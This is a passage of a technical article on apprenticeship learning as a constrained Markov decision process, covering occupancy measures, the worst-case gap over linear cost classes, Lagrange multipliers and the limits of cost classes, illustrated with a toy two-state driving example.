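# Apprenticeship Learning as a Constrained Markov Decision Process: Matching an Expert When the Cost Is Unknown

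## Markov decision processes and demonstrations without a known cost

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions from recordings of another agent, the expert. The recordings show what the expert did in each situation, but they don't show how good or bad each action was. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its usual form, which is to find a way of acting that does about as well as the expert by an unknown standard. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, expressed this aim as a set of constraints, one for each standard that might be the true one. This makes the problem similar to an older model from operations research, the constrained Markov decision process, in which a decision-maker must keep certain costs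 below given limits.

### States, actions and costs

A Markov decision process describes an agent that acts again and again in an uncertain environment. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and pays a cost $c(s,a)$, and a new state arrives at random from a distribution $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$. That distribution depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier, which is the meaning of "Markov". Two more ingredients complete the model: a distribution for the starting state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the weight of a cost by $\gamma$ for every step of delay. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting, with $\pi(a\mid s)$ the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Its expected cost is

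$$\rho_c(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to one, so the expected cost is a weighted average of the per-step costs. If those costs lie between −1 and 1, so does the expected cost.

A simple example is a car with two states, on the road and off it. On the road, the driver can go fast or slowly. Going fast gives the car a 10% chance of being off the road at the next step, while going slowly keeps it on the road. Off the road, the driver can steer back, which always returns the car to the road by the next step, or keep driving on the grass. The trip starts on the road, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

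The useful summary of a policy in such a model is its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr{}_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

For a driver who always goes fast on the road and always steers back when off it, only two pairs have a positive share. The car can be off the road only if it was going fast on the road one step before, so the share for steering back is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times the share for going fast. The two shares sum to one, so they are 0.917 for going fast and 0.083 for steering back.

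Expected cost follows directly. The expected cost at time $t$ is the sum over all pairs of $c(s,a)$ times the probability of that pair at time $t$. Adding up over time first and over pairs afterwards yields

$$\rho_c(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a) = \langle \mu_\pi, c\rangle,$$

the inner product of the occupancy measure with the cost function. If a step off the road costs 1 and everything else is free, the fast driver's expected cost is 0.083. Under a different cost function the shares stay as they are and only the multiplication changes. Anyone with enough recordings can thus estimate an expert's occupancy measure while knowing nothing about the cost.

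Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure $\mu$ but not in the policy $\pi$. For example, a driver who goes fast with probability $p$ on each road step, and always steers back, has an off-road share of $0.09p/(1+0.09p)$, which is nonlinear in $p$. Much of the theory therefore optimizes over $\mu$ rather than $\pi$.

Throughout, lower cost is better and every expected cost is multiplied by $1-\gamma$, as in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2021). Much of the literature uses other conventions. Abbeel and Ng worked with rewards, which an agent maximises, and summed them without the factor, as did Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*. A reward of $r$ is a cost of $-r$, so a value $V$ in their papers becomes $-(1-\gamma)V$ here, and an error of $\varepsilon$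 becomes $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$. Abbeel and Ng set $\gamma$ to 0.99 in their grid experiments, so a shortfall of 1 in their units is 0.01 here. Ho and colleagues minimised costs but left out the factor, as did Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2022) in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, so their results need only be multiplied by $1-\gamma$. An occupancy measure without the factor counts discounted visits and sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$, whereas the normalised measure gives shares of those visits.

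### A cost that is hard to write down

Standard methods for Markov decision processes take the cost function as given. Abbeel and Ng doubted that a designer could usually supply it, and gave highway driving as an example. A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays clear of the kerb and of pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. Both researchers could drive, but neither believed they could state the exact weights for balancing these aims. Syed and colleagues observed that people can usually name what a reward must depend on, such as the car's speed, the position of other cars and the terrain, well before they can give a formula for it.

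The toy car shows why the weights are hard to choose. If each slow step costs $w_{\text{slow}}$ and each off-road step costs $w_{\text{off}}$, always going fast costs $0.083\,w_{\text{off}}$ and always going slowly costs $w_{\text{slow}}$. Going fast is therefore better as long as $w_{\text{off}}$ is less than about 12.1 times $w_{\text{slow}}$. Raising the ratio from 12 to 13 switches the car from always going fast to always going slowly, yet few people could say whether an off-road step is 12 or 13 times as bad as a slow one.

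Abbeel and Ng reported that engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. According to *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), designers of driving rewards still generally work from intuition, combining terms for speed, lane tracking and collisions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight sanity checks to published driving rewards and found pervasive flaws. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) objects to adding all the terms into one number, because this loses the order of priority among them. A reward written by a language model has the same defect if it still adds its terms into a single sum. The objection also applies to apprenticeship learning wherever it assumes that the true cost is a weighted sum. The designer does not have to choose the weights, but the method still assumes that suitable ones exist.

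Demonstrations, by contrast, can be very quick to collect. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment used two minutes of one author steering a simulated car, recorded as 1,200 samples at ten per second. The simulator fixed the speed at 25 metres per second, so the trade-offs concerned lanes, collisions and leaving the road. In the style they called "nice", the driver spent about 60% of the time in the right lane, 20% in the middle lane, 13% in the left lane and 7% off the road on the right, with no collisions. These figures are a coarse occupancy measure, with state-action pairs grouped by lane. In another style, the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible and was in collision nearly 12% of the time. "Expert" therefore means whoever recorded the demonstration, regardless of their skill or intentions.

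*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a similar example from robotics, where a person can show how firmly to grip a wet cup far more easily than specify it. But a short recording mostly captures frequent events. Two minutes of driving without a collision cannot distinguish a driver who crashes once a year from one who crashes once a day, and *DriveVLM-RL* notes that safety-critical situations rarely appear in ordinary driving data.

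### What to do with the recordings

The most direct approach is behaviour cloning, which treats the recordings as a supervised learning problem. Each recorded state is an input, and the expert's action is its label. Training searches for the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability, usually by minimising $-\sum_i \log \pi(a_i\mid s_i)$. This requires neither a cost function nor a model of the environment.

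The weakness of behavioral cloning is that the learner's own actions determine which states it reaches. Suppose the toy expert always goes slowly, and a clone goes fast by mistake on 1% of road steps, so it eventually leaves the road. The recordings contain no off-road state, so training doesn't determine what the clone does there. Its off-road share is 0.0009 if it steers back and 0.0089, about ten times as much, if it continues along the grass, although both versions fit the recordings equally well. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the ratio would be about ninety.

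Researchers call this compounding or cascading error, and they call the mismatch between training states and encountered states covariate shift. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) counts the problem among the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies. However, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that with the logarithmic loss above, the damage grows more slowly with task length than theorists had long believed. One remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches. That requires an expert who is still available, but in Kamoutsi and colleagues' setting the learner has a finite set of recordings and cannot ask for more.

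Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a cost function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, then computes a good policy for that cost by ordinary means. Ho and colleagues explain that it does not suffer from cascading errors, because it fits whole trajectories instead of single actions, and that a cost function can guide behaviour in states the expert never visited. However, they note that most such algorithms must solve a full reinforcement learning problem for every candidate cost they test.

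A more basic difficulty is that behaviour does not determine the cost. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Rescaling a reward does not change which policies are optimal. One policy can also be optimal under two substantively different rewards. For example, every ratio of weights below 12.1 explains equally well why the toy expert always goes fast and steers back.

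Assuming that the expert acts optimally can also lead to wrong conclusions. A careless expert might drive fast but, once off the road, steer back only half the time. If going slowly has a positive cost, this behaviour is optimal only when the weight on off-road driving is zero, so exact inverse reinforcement learning would imply that leaving the road does not matter.

Apprenticeship learning, in the narrower sense that Ho and colleagues and Kamoutsi and colleagues use, seeks a guarantee about performance without identifying the cost. The careless expert, for example, has an off-road share of 0.141 and a slow share of zero. A policy that goes fast and always steers back has an off-road share of 0.083 and the same slow share. Its cost is no higher than the expert's under any pair of non-negative weights, so the true weights don't need to be found. The policy also acts differently from the expert,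 which Syed and colleagues regard as a normal outcome, since the aim is to do at least as well as the expert, whether or not the policy resembles it. The guarantee covers only the costs on the list, so if the true cost also included the passenger's nausea, the policy could do worse than the expert.

In older work, the terms "apprenticeship learning" and "inverse reinforcement learning" overlap. Abbeel and Ng used "apprenticeship learning" for all learning from demonstrations. Their algorithm alternates between guessing a reward and finding the best policy for it, and they called one of its steps inverse reinforcement learning. But they stressed that the algorithm need not recover the true reward, because its guarantee depends on matching the expert's total for each feature of the reward.

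### One known cost and one known limit

In an ordinary constrained Markov decision process nothing is hidden. The designer knows a cost $c$ to minimise, another cost $d$ to keep in check, and a limit $q$:

$$\min_\pi\ \rho_c(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho_d(\pi)\le q.$$

*A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) lists uses of these processes in telecommunication networks, hospital admissions and infrastructure maintenance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the problem with a reward to maximise and unnormalised sums, so a limit of $q$ there corresponds to $(1-\gamma)q$ here.

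For the toy car, let $c$ be 1 for each slow step, let $d$ be 1 for each off-road step, and let the limit be 0.045. Always going fast breaks the limit because the car is off the road for 0.083 of its steps. Always going slowly meets the limit at an expected cost of 1. Under the best policy, the car goes fast on about 52% of road steps, chosen at random, and always steers back when it leaves the road. It spends 0.5 of its steps going fast, 0.455 going slowly and 0.045 off the road, so the expected cost is 0.455. No policy with a fixed action in each state does as well within the limit, which is typical of problems with constraints.

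A Lagrange multiplier turns this into a problem without a constraint. It is a price $\lambda\ge 0$ on each unit by which the policy exceeds the limit, and the Lagrangian adds the resulting charge to the objective:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \rho_c(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(\rho_d(\pi) - q\big).$$

The constrained problem can be written as a game in which one player picks the policy to minimize $L$ and an opponent then picks $\lambda$ to maximize it. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can increase $L$ without bound by raising $\lambda$, but if the policy respects the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda=0$, which leaves $\rho_c(\pi)$. The first player therefore solves the constrained problem. Chen and colleagues use the fact that, with finitely many states and actions, reversing the order of play does not change the value of the game.

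The reversed order is the practical one because fixing the multiplier $\lambda$ leaves an ordinary Markov decision process with cost $c(s,a)+\lambda(d(s,a)-q)$ at each step. For the toy car, always going fast is the best response when $\lambda$ is positive and below 12.1, and $L$ rises with $\lambda$ in this range. Above 12.1, always going slowly is best, and $L$ falls as $\lambda$ increases. $L$ therefore peaks at $\lambda=12.1$, where it equals 0.455, the cost of the best policy under the constraint.

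Knowing the optimal multiplier $\lambda$ is not enough to find that policy. At $\lambda = 12.1$, the two extreme policies and every policy between them give the same value of the Lagrangian, but always going fast still breaks the limit. Chen and colleagues warn that a policy can minimise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier without solving the original problem. The solution must also respect the limit and satisfy complementary slackness, $\lambda(\rho_d(\pi)-q)=0$, so if $\lambda$ is positive, the policy must meet the limit exactly.

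The Lagrange multiplier of 12.1 equals the ratio of weights at which the designer's car switched from speeding to crawling. A Lagrange multiplier is a weight on a cost, and here the limit determines it, so a designer who can say "off the road at most 4.5% of the time" does not have to choose between weights of 12 and 13. An apprentice has no such limit from a designer, but it can estimate the expert's own level of each cost from the recordings.

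## Being no worse than the expert under every cost in a class

Write $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy and $c_{\text{true}}$ for the true cost, the unknown cost function that measures how well the learner has done. The learner's goal is a single inequality:

$$\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi)\le\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi_E).$$

The learner cannot check this inequality, because it does not know the cost on either side. Apprenticeship learning therefore assumes that the true cost belongs to a known set $C$, the cost class, and replaces the goal with one constraint for each cost in the class:

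$$\rho_c(\pi)\le\rho_c(\pi_E)\quad\text{for all } c\in C.$$

Recent work still uses this formulation by Ho and colleagues. For example, *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) assumes that the true reward lies in a known class and therefore looks for a policy that performs well under every reward in that class.

### The worst-case gap

One number is enough to tell whether a policy satisfies the whole family of constraints. It is the worst-case gap, the largest excess of the learner's expected cost over the expert's:

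$$\delta_C(\pi,\pi_E)=\sup_{c\in C}\big(\rho_c(\pi)-\rho_c(\pi_E)\big).$$

For the classes below, some cost attains the supremum, so it is a maximum. If the gap is at most zero, then $\rho_c(\pi)-\rho_c(\pi_E)$ is at most zero for every cost $c$ in the class, because the gap is the maximum of these differences. The learner therefore does no worse than the expert under any cost in the class, including the true cost, which is in the class by assumption. The same argument covers approximate solutions. If the gap is 0.02, the learner's excess over the expert under the true cost is at most 0.02.

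A positive gap means that the learner does worse than the expert under some cost in the class. That cost may not be the true one, so the learner may still do at least as well as the expert under the true cost.

A new expert for the toy car is both hesitant and careless. On the road, this driver goes fast on half of the steps and slowly on the other half. Off the road, the driver steers back only half the time. The slow share is then 0.462 and the off-road share is 0.076. Let $C$ contain every weighted average of two costs, one that charges 1 for each slow step and another that charges 1 for each off-road step.

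A policy that always goes fast and always steers back has a slow share of zero and an off-road share of 0.083. It is far better than the expert under most weightings, but under the worst one, which puts all the weight on off-road driving, it is worse by 0.007. A policy that always goes slowly has a gap of 0.538, which occurs when all the weight is on slow driving.

The worst cost thus changes with the policy. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduce the problem in two steps, which are to find the worst cost for a policy and then to minimise that cost. Doing each step once would not work for the toy car. The best policy against the off-road cost is always to go slowly, which makes slow driving the worst cost. The best policy against slow driving is always to go fast, and the worst cost switches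 back. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accordingly merge the steps into one problem, whose value is the best achievable gap:

$$\alpha^*=\min_\pi\,\max_{c\in C}\big(\rho_c(\pi)-\rho_c(\pi_E)\big).$$

A policy that attains this minimum is an apprentice policy. For the hesitant expert, the apprentice goes fast on about 55% of road steps and always steers back. Its slow share is 0.433 and its off-road share is 0.047, each 0.029 below the expert's, so $\alpha^*$ is −0.029. The apprentice's cost is therefore 0.029 lower than this expert's, whatever the true weights are.

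Kamoutsi and colleagues note that $\alpha^*$ is never above zero, because the learner could copy the expert and get a difference of zero under every cost. This requires a learner that can represent the expert's policy, or another policy with the same expected costs. If the toy learner had to choose one fixed action in each state, its smallest possible gap would be 0.007. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* treats the assumption that the learner can represent the expert as impractical.

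Syed and Schapire had to address this point in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* because their learner uses mixed policies. It draws one deterministic policy at random at the start and follows it, whereas the expert may randomise at every step. They treated the problem as a game in which the learner picks a mixed policy and an opponent picks the weights. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of this game is the same if the opponent moves first. The learner then faces a fixed cost, and for any fixed cost some deterministic policy is optimal and so at least as good as the expert. Some mixed policy therefore brings the gap to zero or below.

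### The expert's own costs as limits

The apprentice's problem has no separate cost to minimise, unlike an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, so any policy that satisfies all the constraints is a solution. Minimising $\delta_C$ adds an objective, because it maximises the smallest margin by which the constraints hold. A designer who knows part of the cost, such as a safety limit, can add it as another constraint.

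Another difference is that the apprentice's limits are the expert's own expected costs, so the expert's policy meets all of them with equality. A designer's limits may be impossible to meet together. For example, no policy for the toy car keeps the slow share below 0.2 and the off-road share below 0.045, because an off-road share of 0.045 requires a slow share of at least 0.455.

Some policy can always meet every limit when the limits are the expert's exact expected costs, but this may not be true when they are estimates. Suppose a driver always goes fast and always steers back, but a short recording shows the car off the road 7% of the time instead of the expected 8.3%. The estimated limits are then 0 for slow driving and 0.07 for off-road driving, and no policy can meet both. Minimising the gap still gives a sensible answer, whereas a solver that requires every constraint to be met would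 report no solution.

Finally, a designer usually sets a handful of limits, while a cost class can contain infinitely many costs, each of which adds a constraint. Even the toy class has one constraint for every weight between zero and one. The learner must check them all without checking each one separately, which is the main reason so much of the literature assumes that costs are weighted sums.

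### Three linear classes

Let $c_1,\dots,c_k$ be known basis costs, and let the class contain sums $c_w=\sum_i w_ic_i$ for some set of allowed weights $w$. Expected cost is linear in the cost function, so the difference between learner and expert under $c_w$ is

$$\rho_{c_w}(\pi)-\rho_{c_w}(\pi_E)=\sum_{i=1}^k w_i d_i,\qquad d_i=\rho_{c_i}(\pi)-\rho_{c_i}(\pi_E).$$

The learner needs only the $k$ differences $d_i$ to compute the worst-case gap, which is the largest value of $\sum_i w_id_i$ over the allowed weights. The gap has a simple formula in the three classes that researchers use most.

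The *convex class* allows weights that are non-negative and sum to one, as in the toy example. Syed and Schapire used it, as did Kamoutsi and colleagues in their 2021 paper. Here the gap is the largest single difference, $\delta_C=\max_i d_i$. To prove this, let $d_{\max}$ be the largest of the differences. Since no weight is negative, $w_id_i\le w_id_{\max}$ for each $i$. Adding these inequalities gives

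$$\sum_i w_id_i\le d_{\max}\sum_i w_i=d_{\max},$$

and putting all the weight on the basis cost with the largest difference attains this bound. The infinite family of constraints is therefore equivalent to just $k$ of them, one for each basis cost. That makes a linear program possible.

Abbeel and Ng allowed positive and negative weights with $\sum_i w_i^2\le1$, which is the *Euclidean unit ball*. The gap is then the Euclidean distance $\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}$ between the learner's and the expert's expected basis costs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no allowed weighting gives a larger value, and weights proportional to the differences reach it. Their theory made the narrower assumption that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most one. Such weights lie inside the ball, so a search over the whole ball includes them.

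Kamoutsi and colleagues (2022) let each weight vary separately between −1 and 1, which makes the set of weights a *box*. The worst weights are 1 wherever the learner's cost is higher than the expert's and −1 wherever it is lower, so the gap is the sum of absolute differences, $\sum_i|d_i|$.

For the toy car and the hesitant expert, the gaps are as follows.

| Policy | Slow share minus expert's | Off-road share minus expert's | Convex class | Euclidean ball | Box |
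|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the expert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast on 55% of road steps, always steers back | −0.029 | −0.029 | −0.029 | 0.041 | 0.058 |
| Always fast, always steers back | −0.462 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Always slow | 0.538 | −0.076 | 0.538 | 0.543 | 0.613 |

Always driving fast is almost good enough in the convex class but scores badly in the ball and the box, because those two classes include costs that reward slow driving.

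All three classes limit the size of the weights. Without a limit, a cost could be multiplied by any number, which would multiply the difference between the learner's and the expert's expected costs by the same number. A policy that was slightly worse than the expert under one cost would then have an infinite gap. The limit loses little generality. If the true weights were 3 for slow driving and 40 for off-road driving, dividing both by 43 would bring them into the convex class without changing which of two policies has the lower expected cost. A gap of 0.01 would then allow an excess of up to 0.43 in the original units. Adding a constant to the cost does not affect the comparison either, because it raises the learner's and the expert's expected costs by the same amount.

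The scale of the basis costs affects which policy has the smallest gap, but not which policies satisfy the constraints. For example, setting the cost of each off-road step to 10 instead of 1 multiplies one of the differences by ten. The designer no longer has to weigh speed against safety, but still makes part of that choice when setting the scale of each basis cost.

### When the learner can beat the expert

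Suppose a class contains $-c$ whenever it contains $c$. The constraint for $-c$ is $-\rho_c(\pi)\le-\rho_c(\pi_E)$, so the learner's expected cost under $c$ must be at least the expert's. The constraint for $c$ requires it to be at most the expert's, so the learner must match the expert under every cost in the class. The gap is now the largest absolute difference between their expected costs, so it cannot be negative, and since $\alpha^*$ cannot be positive, $\alpha^*=0$.

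The Euclidean ball and the box are both symmetric in this way. For the toy car, the gap is zero in either class only if the learner matches the hesitant expert's slow share and off-road share exactly. In such a small model, those two shares determine the whole occupancy measure, so the learner must also copy the expert's carelessness and steer back only half the time. Syed and Schapire raised this objection to Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, under which the learner does neither much worse nor much better than the expert.

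Their remedy was a one-sided class, in which every weight is non-negative. The designer must say whether more of each basis cost is bad, but doesn't need to say how bad. A policy that has a lower value than the expert on every basis cost then beats the expert under all allowed weights.

Syed and Schapire tested the idea in a driving simulator with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove at top speed, ignored collisions and had 1.1 of them per second. A learner that matched features, using an algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, also had 1.1, while the one-sided learner drove just as fast with 0.5. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The feature-matching learner copied this behavior and had 2.23 collisions per second. The one-sided learner drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

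Those results depended a good deal on the designers' knowledge of which features were good. When Syed and Schapire removed the demonstrations and optimised only for the worst-case weights, the learner again drove at medium speed with no collisions and no time off the road, so the bad demonstrations had not improved its driving on these measures.

The minimax theorem shows exactly when a negative gap is possible. If the class is convex and compact (closed and bounded, for the linear classes here), reversing the order of the minimum and the maximum gives

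$$\alpha^*=-\min_{c\in C}\Big(\rho_c(\pi_E)-\min_\pi\rho_c(\pi)\Big).$$

The expression in brackets measures how far the expert falls short of the optimum under $c$. The best achievable gap is therefore the negative of the expert's smallest shortfall across the class, and it is negative only if the expert is suboptimal under every cost in the class. For the hesitant expert, the smallest shortfall occurs when off-road driving weighs 12.1 times as much as slow driving, the ratio at which speeding and crawling are equally good. The expert's cost is then 0.105 and the optimum 0.076, which confirms that no policy can reduce the gap below −0.029.

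It follows that $\alpha^*$ is zero if the expert is optimal for the true cost, a lemma that Kamoutsi and colleagues proved in 2021. It also follows that $\alpha^*$ is zero for every symmetric convex class, because such a class contains the average of $c$ and $-c$, which is zero everywhere, and every policy is optimal for that cost.

The formula also shows a weakness of the worst-case gap as an objective. The careless expert from the earlier example, who always goes fast but steers back only half the time, has a slow share of zero. No policy can improve on that, so $\alpha^*$ is zero even in the one-sided class. A learner that always steers back and an exact copy of the expert both have a gap of zero, so minimising the gap does not favour the better driver. The same problem arises with Syed and Schapire's fast demonstrator, whose speed no policy could exceed. The one-sided learner halved collisions,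 but Syed and Schapire's guarantee did not imply this improvement.

The guarantee from a one-sided class also depends on its signs being correct. If the true cost penalised speed, so that slow driving was a benefit, the toy apprentice with a gap of −0.029 would be worse than the expert by 0.029, and a learner that always went fast would be worse by 0.462. Syed and Schapire therefore recommend including both a feature and its negative when the sign of its cost is uncertain. Designers can do this for individual features. If the toy class contains slow driving with both signs and off-road driving with one, the learner must keep the slow share at 0.462 but can still reduce the off-road share from 0.076 to 0.044 by always steering back.

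*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses rewards and calls the gap an integral probability metric, a statistical term for the largest difference in averages across a class of functions. The gap is comparable to a distance when the class is symmetric, but with a one-sided class it can be negative, unlike a distance.

### A true cost outside the class

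The whole argument so far rests on the assumption that the true cost is in $C$. If it is not, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how close the class comes. Let $\hat c$ be the cost in $C$ nearest to the true one, let $e=c_{\text{true}}-\hat c$ be the error, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest absolute value of $e$ at any state-action pair. Substituting $c_{\text{true}}=\hat c+e$ gives

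$$\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi)-\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi_E)=\big(\rho_{\hat c}(\pi)-\rho_{\hat c}(\pi_E)\big)+\langle\mu_\pi,e\rangle-\langle\mu_{\pi_E},e\rangle.$$

The bracketed term is at most $\delta_C(\pi,\pi_E)$, because $\hat c$ is in the class. An occupancy measure consists of non-negative shares that sum to one, so $\langle\mu_\pi,e\rangle$ is an average of errors and lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The same is true of the expert's term. Hence

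$$\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi)-\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi_E)\le\delta_C(\pi,\pi_E)+2\varepsilon.$$

In Syed and Schapire's performance theorem, the same term is $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ because they do not normalise their sums. Abbeel and Ng described the loss as a "graceful degradation" proportional to the largest error.

The factor of two is often pessimistic. The errors cancel wherever the learner and the expert spend equal time, so $\varepsilon\sum_{s,a}|\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_E}(s,a)|$ can replace $2\varepsilon$. Suppose the toy car's passenger gets nauseous at speed, which adds 0.1 to the true cost of each fast step, and the class omits this. For the apprentice with a gap of −0.029, the simple bound allows a true cost up to 0.171 higher than the expert's. The absolute differences between the two occupancy measures sum to 0.133, so the sharper bound is −0.016, and the apprentice still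 beats the expert. Its actual advantage is 0.023, because it spends only slightly more time going fast than the expert does.

Neither bound helps much when the class omits something rare and serious. If a collision has a true cost of 1 and no cost in the class accounts for collisions, $\varepsilon$ may be as large as 1. The simple bound is then uninformative when the gap is zero, because the expected costs of any two policies differ by at most 2 when costs lie between −1 and 1. The sharper bound remains useful only if the learner's occupancy measure stays close to the expert's, which the constraints in $C$ do not ensure.

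### How large to make the class

Leaving out a basis cost makes the constraints easier to satisfy, sometimes much too easy. If the toy class contained only the off-road cost, the best policy would be to always go slowly, with a gap of −0.076 relative to the hesitant expert, compared with −0.029 in the class with both costs. A strongly negative gap may therefore mean that the class is missing a cost. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give such omissions as part of the reason why traditional apprenticeship learning can fail to imitate an expert well. The learner uses the demonstrations only through the costs in the class, so it loses information about any behaviour that those costs don't measure.

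Kamoutsi and colleagues defend small classes by arguing that the true cost usually depends on a few key properties. They add that the basis costs can be complicated nonlinear functions, which a program could learn from unlabeled raw observations. However, Junca and Leiva (2025) point out in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* that somebody has to determine the basis costs first, which is generally difficult.

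Enlarging the class makes it more likely to contain the true cost, or something close to it. But every added cost adds a constraint, so fewer policies satisfy them all. As the class grows, each policy's gap can rise but not fall. The same is true of $\alpha^*$, which is at most zero, so there is less room to improve on the expert.

At the extreme, the class contains every cost function with values between −1 and 1. By the same reasoning as for the box, the gap is then the sum of absolute differences between the two occupancy measures, so a gap of zero requires the learner to match the expert's occupancy of every state-action pair. Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain that this is impractical in large problems because there is one constraint for each pair, and a limited set of recordings leaves out many pairs. The learner would have to avoid the missing pairs, even those the expert would have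 visited in a longer recording.

Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment had 128 by 128 cells and four actions, which makes 65,536 state-action pairs. They divided the grid into 64 square regions and used one feature for each, so they needed 64 averages from the expert's recordings instead of a share for every state-action pair. On average, only about six of the regions carried any reward. They also ran a version in which they told the learner which regions those were, but not their values.

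The choice of weights also affects how estimation errors add up. Suppose the estimates from the recordings are off by 0.01 for the expert's share of each of the 64 regions, too high in half of them and too low in the rest. In the convex class, the worst weighting puts all its weight on a single region, so the estimated gap is wrong by at most 0.01. The error can reach 0.08 in the Euclidean ball and 0.64 in the box. These figures are comparable because the regions do not overlap, which keeps the costs in all three classes between −1 and 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis contains a term for this effect, the largest estimation error over all rewards in the class.

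One response to the whole dilemma is to let a neural network represent the cost. Junca and Leiva instead keep the class of all costs between −1 and 1 but add a rough initial guess $c_0$ at the true cost. The opponent who picks the worst cost then pays a penalty for moving away from the guess:

$$\min_\pi\max_{c\in C}\Big(\rho_c(\pi)-\rho_c(\pi_E)-\kappa\,\|c-c_0\|_2^2\Big).$$

Here $\kappa\ge0$ measures confidence in the guess, and the norm sums squared errors over all state-action pairs. At $\kappa=0$ the learner must match the expert's occupancy measure. As $\kappa$ grows, the learner relies more on the guess and less on the demonstrations.

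The penalty weakens the guarantee, allowing the optimal policy's true cost to exceed the expert's by up to $\kappa\|c_{\text{true}}-c_0\|_2^2$. Copying the expert gives the objective a value of at most zero, so the optimal policy does too, and inserting the true cost into the objective gives the bound. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, a guess $c_0$ that was wrong by 0.1 at every state-action pair would have a squared error of 655, so $\kappa$ would have to be below about 0.0015 for the bound to be less than 1. The prior can guide the learner towards plausible costs, but in a large problem a meaningful guarantee requires a very accurate guess or a very small $\kappa$.

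Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe a bound by Foster and colleagues that does not require naming a class of costs. It applies to any bounded reward, as long as the learner's probability distribution over whole trajectories is close to the expert's, which is a much stronger requirement than matching a few averages. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that the bound may be uninformative if none of the learner's available policies comes close to the expert's behaviour.

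## The linear program and its Lagrange multipliers

For the convex class, finding an apprentice policy means solving

$$\min_\pi\,\max_{i=1,\dots,k}\big(\rho_{c_i}(\pi)-\rho_{c_i}(\pi_E)\big).$$

A policy determines both what the agent does in a state and how often it reaches that state. Expected cost depends on the product of the two, so the problem is non-convex in the policy. It becomes a linear program if a solver chooses the occupancy measure first and then computes the policy from it. The maximum over $k$ numbers is easy to handle in a linear program.

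### Averaging policies and averaging occupancy measures

A set is convex if it contains the average of any two of its members. A function is convex if its value at the average of two points is never above the average of its values at those points. In a convex problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall, so a solver can stop there.

The toy car violates both conditions. Suppose a designer wants a slow share of at most 0.35. Anna goes fast on 50% of road steps and never steers back once she is on the grass, which gives her a slow share of 0.345. Ben goes fast on 64% of road steps and always steers back, which gives him a slow share of 0.340. Both meet the limit, but a driver with the average of their probabilities, who goes fast on 57% of road steps and steers back half the time, has a slow share of 0.393 and exceeds it. This driver is on the road for 91% of all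 steps, compared with an average of 82% for Anna and Ben, and so has many more steps on which to go slowly.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, describe the same two defects for constrained Markov decision processes in general, namely a non-concave reward and a non-convex set of permitted policies. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a small example where the value is non-concave in the policy even though the environment is deterministic. Non-convexity rules out using a standard convex solver, but Ding and colleagues proved that one gradient method still reaches the global optimum.

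Another way to combine Anna and Ben is to toss a coin before the trip and let the winner drive throughout. This mixed policy has a slow share of 0.343, which is exactly the average of theirs and within the limit. Its occupancy measure is also the average of theirs, and every expected cost is linear in that measure.

### The flow constraints

A solver cannot choose the shares freely. No driver of the toy car can spend all the time going fast on the road, because going fast sometimes takes the car off it. With $\nu_0(s)$ for the probability of starting in state $s$, the flow constraints are

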